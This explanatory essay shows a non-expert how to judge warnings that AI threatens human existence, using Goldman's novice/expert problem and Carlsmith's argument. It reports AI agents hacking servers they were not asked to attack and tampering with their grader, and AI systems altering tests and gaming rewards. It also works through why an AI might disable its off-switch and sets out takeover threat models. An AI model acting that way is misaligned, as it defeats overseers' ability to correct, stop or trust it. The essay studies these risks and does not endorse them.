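# Whether AI threatens human existence, and how a non-expert can judge the warnings of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others

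## The claim that AI could end humanity, and the problem it sets for a non-expert

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming or planning. Some scientists and technology leaders warn that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of humanity's future. The idea dates back to at least 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

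Two famous versions of the claim date from 2014. In October, Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). In December, the physicist Stephen Hawking said in an interview that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The BBC's report of the interview, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for a good while.

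By 2026 the people who build the most advanced systems were giving similar warnings. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Sam Altman, who runs its competitor, OpenAI, told the same meeting that "we could lose control of the future to AI." ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports both remarks. Earlier that month, Amodei had published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Musk, by then the head of an AI developer himself, replied, "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Hundreds of AI experts and other public figures had already signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that places the danger beside pandemics and nuclear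 war.

Other equally distinguished researchers think this is wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) with LeCun, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Because both sides include distinguished scientists, a reader with no training in the field cannot settle the matter by comparing credentials.

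### What the terms mean

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to a 2002 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe.

Extinction is the simpler half of the definition. It would happen if, for example, an engineered disease reached every community on Earth and nobody survived. But the term is easy to apply too broadly. ABC7 Los Angeles lists a disease that kills most of the world's population as one feared misuse of AI. If one person in ten survived, about 800 million people would remain. That would be the worst event in history, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recovered.

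Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Suppose that AI systems run the power stations, banks and armies, and that no vote, strike or court order can change what those systems do. People would then be disempowered whether they lived comfortably or miserably. "Loss of control" is a broader term for any situation in which people cannot correct or stop AI systems, including local and brief ones. It amounts to disempowerment only when it is general and permanent.

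Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, but a single system that could replace an accountant, a chemist and a lawyer, and then learn a fourth profession, would be close. ABC7 Los Angeles calls the term loosely defined and requires only that AI match human abilities "across a broad range of intellectual tasks". So two people can agree about what AI systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI is near or already here.

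Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It would do better physics than the best physicist and negotiate better than the best diplomat. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, told TVW that the AI field is trying to build such systems without knowing how to do so safely.

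Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. It fails in a small way when a programmer asks for code that passes a set of tests and the system alters the tests. Something similar happened on a larger scale in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how those agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance. Altman used the word "alignment" more broadly at the United Nations. According to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*, his meaning includes keeping AI under human control and having it reflect human values. Those are separate demands, since a system could faithfully pursue the goals of a user whose values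 are terrible.

A person's p(doom) is their own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Musk's is roughly 20%. According to Axios, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, so two people who give the same figure may be estimating the chance of different outcomes.

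### Existential threats and lesser harms

Most of the harm people fear from AI is not existential. The BBC report on Hawking mentioned a nearer worry, that clever machines might quickly destroy millions of jobs. Criminals can use a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account. An error in hospital software could kill hundreds of patients before anyone traced it. These harms are serious, and a government might reasonably spend more effort on them than on preventing extinction. But a society survives them, and can compensate victims, change laws or withdraw the product.

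The categories differ more in permanence than in size. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of September 2026 a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be an economic disaster on the scale of a war, but people could recover from it. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described recent hacking by AI agents as early warning shots. Such hacking is evidence about how AI systems behave, and it may bear on the existential claim, but a listener who accepts that AI will cause expensive break-ins still needs a separate argument to conclude that it will end humanity.

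People can reject the existential claim and still think AI is dangerous. LeCun thinks the biggest danger is that a few owners will capture AI and so control what everybody reads and hears. Bostrom's definition would cover that too if their control became worldwide and permanent. The existential threat usually takes one of two forms: AI systems escape human control, or people such as terrorists or a rogue state use AI to do something irreversible. In the second case, the AI may obey its users throughout.

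### The novice/expert problem

Philosophers studied the non-expert's problem long before it concerned AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form in *Experts*, where he calls it the novice/expert problem. He asks whether people who cannot judge a subject directly, and who will not become specialists in time, can still be justified in trusting one expert over a rival. Goldman's novice either has no opinions about the subject or does not trust them enough to use them to choose between the experts. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman disputes this because a novice may lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and yet have reasons of a different sort for thinking that the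 expert's reasons are better than the rival's.

He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is.

How much of an expert's case a novice can check depends on which of its statements are what Goldman calls *esoteric* and which are *exoteric*. An esoteric statement belongs to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement is one whose truth a novice may be able to establish. The claim that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers is exoteric for practical purposes, because the company disclosed it and newspapers reported it. The claim that present training methods would give a superintelligent system goals its makers never intended is esoteric. Some statements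 are esoteric because the novice does not understand the words, but hardly anyone can check the claim that "AI could kill everyone", even though any adult understands it.

A claim that only experts can check may also become one that anyone can check. Goldman's example is an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, only someone with astronomical training could say whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. Many claims about AI will become checkable in the same way, including claims about what the next generation of systems will do. The claim about extinction is an exception, because if it comes true nobody will be left to check it.

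The word "expert" is also ambiguous. In Goldman's strong sense, experts hold many true beliefs about the main questions of their field and can use them to answer new ones. In a weaker sense, experts only need to know the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Many people are experts on AI in the weaker sense, but it is doubtful that anyone is a strong expert on whether AI could cause human extinction. Hinton told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

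### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can use when experts disagree: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, how third parties rate them (including through formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments can help a novice in two ways. If the novice can judge the premises and the reasoning is plain, they can follow the argument and accept its conclusion. If the premises take expertise to judge, the novice can still watch how the dispute goes. When one expert answers every objection and the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, Goldman takes this as a fallible sign that the first knows more. Quick, fluent delivery is a much poorer sign, because lawyers coach witnesses to produce it.

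Goldman warns that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion if they would repeat whatever the guru believed. Counting the experts who sign a statement, though easy, can therefore overstate the support for it. Appraisals and credentials also depend on the opinions of other experts. A doctorate, for example, certifies that the holder has mastered what established people in the field regard as fundamental. Credentials are good for telling a researcher from an impostor, but much less useful for choosing between two winners of the same prize.

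Goldman illustrates the problem of interests with a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap could have arisen without anyone lying, because an interest can bias a sincere opinion. Financial interests are also among the easier sources of bias for an outsider to find. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot because there is no unbiased colleague to compare with the others.

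Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources. If a forecaster repeatedly makes esoteric claims that later turn out to be true, and could not have done so by guessing, the forecaster evidently knows something. A novice can see this without learning how the forecaster does it, but often cannot get hold of the record. Goldman's overall verdict on the five sources is mixed.

### How much one statement should change a belief

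Suppose the novice has gathered such evidence about a speaker, and the speaker says that AI threatens humanity's existence. How far should the listener's opinion move? The tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(warning, if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning, if the danger is not real)

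Suppose 1,000 new technologies look equally worrying to an outsider, but 50 of them (5%) are dangerous. A scientist warns about 60% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 20 = 3. The scientist therefore gives 30 correct warnings (60% of 50) and 190 false alarms (20% of 950), or 220 warnings in all. Someone who hears one of these warnings and knows nothing else should put the probability that the technology is dangerous at 30 ÷ 220, or about 14%.

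The calculation is shorter with odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by the ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 19, which is 3 chances in 22, again about 14%. The warning has nearly tripled the listener's estimate, but the danger is still probably not real. A listener who began at 30% would go to about 56% after the same warning, so two people can trust a speaker equally and still end up with very different estimates.

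Only the ratio of the two frequencies matters. A scientist who warned about 90% of dangerous technologies and 30% of harmless ones would raise the listener's estimate just as much. One who warned about everything would have a ratio of 1, so the estimate would stay at 5% however eminent the scientist was. If an expert is half as likely to deny a danger when it is real as when it is not, a denial lowers the estimate from 5% to about 2.6%.

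Nobody can look up the true ratio for Hawking or Amodei, and the 3 here is only an illustration. But the formula shows why it helps to ask about a speaker's knowledge and motives. Knowledge of the subject raises the ratio, because an informed person's warnings depend more on whether the danger exists. A motive to warn whether or not the danger exists lowers the ratio. Goldman applies the ratio to what an expert believes, but the public hears only what the expert chooses to say, which is another reason to ask about interests.

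A non-expert can start by restating the warning as a definite claim, since no one can estimate a ratio for a vague one. The next step is to follow the argument behind the claim and compare it with the public evidence. The non-expert can then ask what the speaker was in a position to know and stood to gain, and how past forecasts have turned out. After that, they can weigh the views of other experts, and only then settle on a rough probability and decide what to do about it.

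## Restating a warning so that it can be checked

Most people come across these warnings as a single quoted sentence in a news story, which can leave out nearly everything worth checking. "The dam could fail" gives a town little to go on. "If the river passes nine metres this winter, water will probably get under the east wall and the dam will burst" is much more useful because it includes an event (the dam bursts), a condition (the river passes nine metres), a mechanism (water gets under the wall), a date (this winter) and a rough probability ("probably").

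To restate a warning about AI, a reader first finds the speaker's own words, preferably in a transcript or a text the speaker signed, and the question that prompted them. The reader then writes down the same five parts. If the speaker left one out, the reader writes "none given", because filling the gap with something the speaker said on another occasion may produce a claim that nobody ever made.

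### Hawking, 2014 to 2017

Hawking's best-known warning about AI comes from a BBC interview in December 2014: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." The fact-checking site Snopes (2023) confirmed that the quotation is genuine after the New York Post ran the warning as a story in May 2023, five years after Hawking's death. Readers who assumed the warning was as recent as the story would have thought he was talking about ChatGPT.

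Hawking gave his warning in answer to a question about his typing software. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. Intel had developed a new system for him, with software from the British company SwiftKey that learned how he thought and suggested his next word. He said that primitive AI of this kind had proved very useful. He feared a machine that could match or surpass humans, because he expected it to develop without human help and to "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". People, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

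The event Hawking warned of is the end of the human race, although "superseded" is a weaker word, since horses still exist after tractors superseded them. The condition is that somebody develops full artificial intelligence, which is roughly AGI. The mechanism is that the machine redesigns itself, though whether a machine could do this is a separate question. Hawking gave no date or probability.

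He also said "could" in the famous sentence but "would" when he described the mechanism. He may have thought disaster was nearly certain once full AI existed, and been unsure only whether people would build it. Or he may have thought disaster was one of several possible results. Nothing in the interview shows which he meant.

An article Hawking co-wrote seven months earlier favours the milder reading. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (May 2014), he, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history. They added that it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". On this wording, catastrophe requires people both to build the technology and to fail to make it safe.

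The article is more detailed than the interview in other ways. The four scientists placed autonomous weapons in the near term and economic upheaval in the medium term. Further ahead, they wrote, machines might repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they traced to Irving Good in 1965. Such machines might outwit financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. The article gives no numerical estimate, and the closest it comes to a date is a comparison with aliens who send word that they will arrive in a few decades.

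Hawking returned to the subject in November 2017, in a video address to the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. He said AI could be the "worst event in the history of our civilization" unless people learned to prepare for the risks and avoid them. UPI (2017) reports four dangers from the speech: powerful autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, economic disruption, and an AI with "a will of its own" that could destroy humanity. Only the last requires a machine to turn against people. An event could also be the worst in history without causing extinction, since humanity has survived the worst one so far.

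He was not predicting any of this. He said people might be helped infinitely by AI, ignored by it or "conceivably destroyed", and "We just don't know". TechRadar's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns AI could ‘conceivably destroy’ civilization*, used the worst of these possibilities, although the article noted that he had spoken with as much optimism as caution. Rollo Carpenter, whom the BBC had quoted in 2014 as a less gloomy voice, had described the same three possibilities in nearly the same words, but he thought the good one was more likely. It is hard to tell how confident Hawking was. *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty* (Detrick, 2017) reports that a week before Lisbon he had told Wired that he thought AI would eventually replace humans.

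### Musk, 2014 to 2026

"With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," Musk said in his October 2014 talk. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) also quotes his next remark, about the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon: "Didn't work out". Without the metaphor, the claim is that the makers of a powerful AI will wrongly believe they can control it. Musk also called AI the "biggest existential threat", which ranks it above other threats but doesn't give a probability, since the biggest of several small risks may still be small. He did not describe what the AI would do once out of control, or give a date.

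Musk later put numbers on the risk. At the Abundance Summit in 2024, he estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI might end humanity, according to Windows Central. In October of that year, he told an audience in Riyadh that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", as Fortune (2024) reported. The second claim is broader, because AI could go bad in many ways without ending humanity.

On 28 February 2025, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a good outcome was 80% likely, with "only 20% chance of annihilation". The 20% should not be recorded as his estimate of human extinction. Sportskeeda quotes more of the exchange, in which the bad outcome he went on to describe was an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering someone. A tyranny like that would leave most people alive. The two figures also add up to 100%, so "annihilation" has to cover every outcome that is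 not good, including the tyranny. Musk did give a date in the interview, but it was for AI becoming smarter than all humans combined, which he expected by 2029 or 2030, according to Deccan Herald.

In April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk reportedly told a jury that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026). Three months later, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed him at length. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of the interview, shows that Minton Beddoes brought up the 10% to 20% chance of "killer robots wiping out humanity" and asked whether he had changed his view. "I still think there's risk associated with AI and robots," he replied. "It's not zero." When she asked again about the figure, he said that in the long run we are all dead and began to talk about the heat death of the universe. He neither repeated nor withdrew the estimate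 in that exchange.

He was clearer about control. Minton Beddoes asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years' time, and he answered, "I think it is unlikely." The answer is ambiguous, but he evidently meant that human control was unlikely, because he added that nobody could imagine chimpanzees in charge of vastly more intelligent beings. He also thought AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that he could not stop its progress even if he wanted to. He said that if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thought the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone.

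In September 2026 an interviewer at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles asked Elon Musk whether we would all be dead within ten years. Musk joked that we would all die some day anyway. When the interviewer pressed him on how AI could threaten humanity, he said it would be bad if AI seized control of military systems and, for example, ordered the launch of a nuclear weapon, according to TRT Haber. This is the most concrete event in any of his warnings, but it falls short of describing an existential catastrophe because he did not say how one launch would permanently ruin humanity.

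The following month he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that AI might be an existential threat and that he could do nothing to stop it, so he had chosen to take part and perhaps steer it (Lenta.ru's *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026)). In Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese version of the conversation, Musk also says that superintelligence would treat people like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance instead of ruling them. He says the danger would come from training an AI to accept contradictory statements as true. His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to deliver its crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and decides to deliver them dead. These remarks have been translated and edited, so their general sense is more reliable than their exact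 wording.

### A headline checked against the interview

IBTimes UK's headline on the July interview begins *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* and continues "Elon Musk Accepts 20% Chance of AI Annihilation". The first part is a fair summary, except that it changes "unlikely" to "won't". The second part is less accurate. Minton Beddoes gave a range of 10% to 20%, and Musk replied "not zero", but the headline gives only the top of her range. Neither of them said "annihilation" in this exchange, though Musk had used the word with Rogan seventeen months earlier.

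The article below the headline reports that Musk repeated his earlier estimate. The summary above the transcript makes the same mistake, so even a reader who looked up the original could come away with the wrong claim if they read only the summary. The Economist's own article about the interview, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, does not mention the figure. It reports that AI can move him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, which may describe his state of mind better than a percentage does.

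### What a signature commits a signer to

In January 2015, Hawking and Musk both signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter never mentions extinction, though people often cite it as a warning that AI could end humanity. It recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and on avoiding "potential pitfalls". One passage, including the remark that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, comes almost word for word from the article that Hawking had co-signed the previous May. The letter leaves out the article's statement that AI might be the last event in human history. An attached list of research priorities does discuss losing control of superintelligent systems, as a question to study.

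The mild wording attracted people who disagreed about almost everything else. LeCun signed, and so did Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and thought that press coverage of the dangers was one-sided. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed too. So a signature shows that the signer wanted more safety research, and very little about how likely they thought a catastrophe was. (The institute's page carries the date 28 October 2015, but CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, announced the letter on 11 January.)

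The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of 30 May 2023 calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signers commit themselves to the view that the risk exists and deserves a great deal of effort, but not to a mechanism, date, probability or policy. One signer might put the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 50%, and either could oppose a pause in AI development. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble said the aim was to "open up discussion". A short statement suits that aim because more people can agree to it.

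The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has a stronger headline than the statement it announces, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement compares priorities, not the size of the risks. Someone who thought AI a tenth as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity could sign the statement and reject the headline. The centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so there is little doubt that Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Hinton agreed to the statement. Musk is not among the notable signers it lists, and Hawking had died in 2018.

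### The warnings side by side

| Warning | Event | Condition | Mechanism | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and three others, May 2014 | Creating AI is the last event in human history | People build AI and do not learn to avoid the risks | Machines repeatedly improve themselves and outwit people | Loosely, some decades ahead | None given ("might") |
| Musk, October 2014 | "Biggest existential threat" | None given | Makers wrongly think they can control AI | None given | None given |
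| Hawking, December 2014 | End of the human race | Someone develops full AI | AI redesigns itself faster than humans can evolve | None given | None given ("could") |
| Open letter, January 2015 | Unspecified "pitfalls" | None given | None given | None given | None given |
| Hawking, November 2017 | Worst event in the history of civilisation, conceivably destruction | People do not prepare | Weapons, oppression, economic disruption or an AI with its own will | None given | None given ("we just don't know") |
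| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Extinction | None given | None given | None given | None given |
| Musk, February 2025 | "Annihilation", illustrated by a tyranny | None given | An all-powerful, oppressive AI | None given | 20% |
| Musk, July 2026, on extinction | Robots wipe out humanity (the interviewer's words) | None given | None given | None given | "Not zero" |
| Musk, July 2026, on control | Humans are no longer in control | None given | AI becomes vastly more intelligent than people | Within ten years | Likely |
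| Musk, September 2026 | AI seizes military systems and perhaps launches a nuclear weapon | Developers do not take more precautions | AI escapes its restrictions | None given | None given |
| Musk, October 2026 | An unspecified existential threat; humans lose final control | None given | AI outthinks people; contradictory training makes it dangerous | None given | None given |

Hawking's warnings were fairly consistent. In all three texts, the danger came after a large advance in AI, and in two of them it also depended on people failing to prepare. By 2017, though, he had added people's misuse of AI to the older fear of a machine that escapes control.

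Musk has consistently said that people cannot expect to control something much cleverer than themselves. The event he fears has changed from one occasion to the next, but the probability he gives has stayed at roughly 10% to 20%, which is a reason to doubt that the figure measures any one thing. His proposals have changed even more. In 2014 he asked for international regulation, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. By July 2026 he would not have stopped AI development even if he could, and he proposed that the leading companies inspect each other's models before release. This doesn't necessarily mean he thinks the danger has shrunk, since he could believe that AI is both dangerous and unstoppable.

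His remarks in July 2026 also show that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends heavily on how the term is defined. If only extinction counts, the highest figure anyone can fairly attribute to him is about 20%. If permanent disempowerment counts too, he seems to think a catastrophe is more likely than not, even though he expects that future to be pleasant. This is because he expects humans to lose control within ten years, and there is no obvious way to regain it if the comparison with chimpanzees holds.

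Anyone will be able to check that forecast about control in July 2036. Hawking's warning has no date, and no one can show it to be false until full AI exists. For now, a reader can only examine the mechanism he describes and ask whether people would be unable to stop a machine that improves itself.

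## Following the argument for an existential threat

Hawking's self-improving machine is one part of a longer argument. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the most careful version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and looks for the weak points in each. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the strongest version in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally if the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Lawfare's review).

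With Carlsmith's steps slightly regrouped, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. These systems will pursue goals.
3. Their makers will not be able to set those goals reliably.
4. Systems with the wrong goals will gain power and keep it.
5. People will not correct this in time.
6. The result will be permanent, and far worse than the future people could otherwise have had.

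Therefore, AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all six premises has to accept the conclusion, but critics dispute whether most of the premises are true, especially the third and the fifth. How strongly each premise is worded also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares defend something close to "will" throughout, while Carlsmith defends only "might". He put the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%.

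### Premise 1: people will build AI far more capable than themselves

The main reason to believe this is that human ability does not seem to be a natural limit. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the argument, points out that the birth canal limits the size of the human brain, while developers can enlarge a computer by connecting more chips. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and a modern processor runs about ten million times faster. Fast hardware does not guarantee good thinking, but machines have overtaken people quickly in some fields. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best in about a year.

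Carlsmith's argument doesn't require superintelligence, only systems that outperform the best people at some of the work that brings power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.

LeCun, the best-known critic of the argument, largely accepts this premise. In a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every field. He doubts that companies will get there by enlarging today's language models (systems that learn to predict text), because he thinks these models plan badly and understand little about the physical world. Yet Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he has also said human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably through other designs. He therefore disagrees about the method and the date. Since even he expects machines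 to match people, a layperson can reasonably accept that they eventually will, but has to rely on specialists to say when.

### The intelligence explosion

Hawking's mechanism would make the first premise come true suddenly. It goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper the statistician Irving Good wrote in 1965 (Good, 1966). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

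He wrote in the paper's abstract that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

By Good's definition, the machine could design a better one. Whether repeated redesign leads to an explosion in ability depends on how the gains change from one round to the next. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by 10 points on some scale of ability. If each later gain is 80% of the one before, all the later rounds together add only 40 points. If each is 110% of the one before, the total grows without limit.

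Physical limits could shrink the gains. A machine that designs a better chip still has to wait for a factory to make it, and Carlsmith also lists experiments and data as possible bottlenecks. The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks a machine might avoid creating a cleverer successor, because it could not be sure of controlling the successor's goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss his work in their review of the arguments in *Artificial Intelligence*.

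Only people who know how AI research works can estimate which pattern is more likely, and they disagree. A non-expert does not need to settle the question, because Carlsmith's argument does not assume an explosion. People could also lose control to systems that improved gradually. An explosion would mainly leave them less time to correct their mistakes.

### Premise 2: these systems will pursue goals

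A goal in this sense need not involve feelings. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps choosing moves that lead towards checkmate and makes a new plan whenever its opponent spoils the old one. Carlsmith adds another requirement, which a chess program does not meet. A dangerous system must understand its situation well enough to predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if someone tried to switch it off, and it must use those predictions in its plans.

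Companies have an obvious reason to build such systems. Running a factory or a research project requires noticing what has gone wrong and finding another way to the same result, and customers will pay for software that can do this. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal.

The engineer Eric Drexler disagrees, arguing that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. For example, a company might divide a chief executive's work among several programs. One would propose plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, and a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. None of these programs would have the goal of enriching the company, but Carlsmith, who discusses this example, points out that together they would behave like a single planner with that goal. People could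 check the work as it passed between programs, but people are slow, so competition would push companies to remove such checks.

A layperson can check most of this premise, because AI companies openly sell agents that carry out long tasks. It is harder to tell how lasting an agent's goals are. An agent that spends an afternoon repairing a program and then stops has a goal only in a weak sense. The later premises need a system that has goals in a stronger sense and pursues the same end in many situations over a long time. Carlsmith warns that people can slip from the weak sense to the strong one partway through the argument. Each premise may then sound true even though the conclusion does not follow.

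### Premise 3: their makers cannot reliably set those goals

Developers start a modern AI system with billions of random numbers, called weights, and run an automatic process that adjusts them to make correct answers more likely. After billions of repetitions the system gives intelligent answers, but its developers have not written its goals line by line and cannot reliably tell from the numbers how it will behave in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to growing a plant, which a gardener can do without knowing much about DNA, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

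Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It learned to steer in circles and collect the same points repeatedly instead of winning the race.

Developers can also reward the right thing and still get a system with the wrong goal. Carlsmith describes a system that learns to reach the exit of a maze. If a green arrow marks the exit in every practice maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows instead, and nobody will notice until it enters a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened to people. Evolution favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, and people developed a taste for sweetness as a result, so they now make sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy.

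Making a machine more intelligent would not necessarily solve the problem, because it could understand what its makers want and still act against it, just as an employee can understand a company's aims perfectly while stealing from it.

LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that the claim of an existential risk was "preposterous". He thinks AI should be made safe by designing it differently. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he proposes building fixed objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. On this view, safety is an engineering problem, like making aircraft safe.

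Someone would still have to state the guardrails in a form that a machine can check. This is much harder for a rule against harming people than for a rule against entering a marked area, because a system might follow the wording in ways that nobody foresaw. LeCun admits that engineers do not yet have a good design for a superintelligent system. Yudkowsky and Soares say that present techniques would fail, but they do not think alignment is impossible, as Steven Adler's review of their book points out. LeCun says that different techniques would work, so he and Yudkowsky could both be right about methods. If they are, the danger depends on which kind of system companies build first.

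The step from an imperfect goal to a deadly one is more doubtful. *The Problem* argues that most possible goals would be very bad for people, because humans could not survive in most of the states a superintelligence might bring about. But developers do not pick goals at random. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose objection Bales and colleagues discuss, points out that human intentions and training materials limit the goals a system is likely to acquire. A system that learned from human writing and human approval might have slightly wrong but tolerable goals.

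Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks evidence. They have a stake, since they were responding to claims that their own AI work will destroy the world, but their complaint is fair on this step of the argument. The comparison with evolution illustrates how a goal can go astray, but it cannot show how far an AI system's goals will.

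Carlsmith gave his own version of this premise a probability of only 40%. A layperson can see how training might produce the wrong goal, but judging whether better methods will arrive before the systems become dangerous requires specialist knowledge.

### Premise 4: systems with the wrong goals would gain power and keep it

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, time and computing power. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Bostrom's list of these includes survival, keeping the same final goal, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources.

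A machine would not need an instinct for survival to resist being switched off. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, but a 30% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. If it disables the switch, the chance rises to 90%. The result is the same whether the task is to cure a disease or to win at chess. It changes only if the system's goal includes stopping when told, because disabling the switch would then count as a failure. So this premise depends heavily on the previous one.

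OpenAI found a simple form of the same behaviour in a game. It trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space and rewarded them only for staying hidden or finding the others. But they also learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps, because the team that controlled these was more likely to win.

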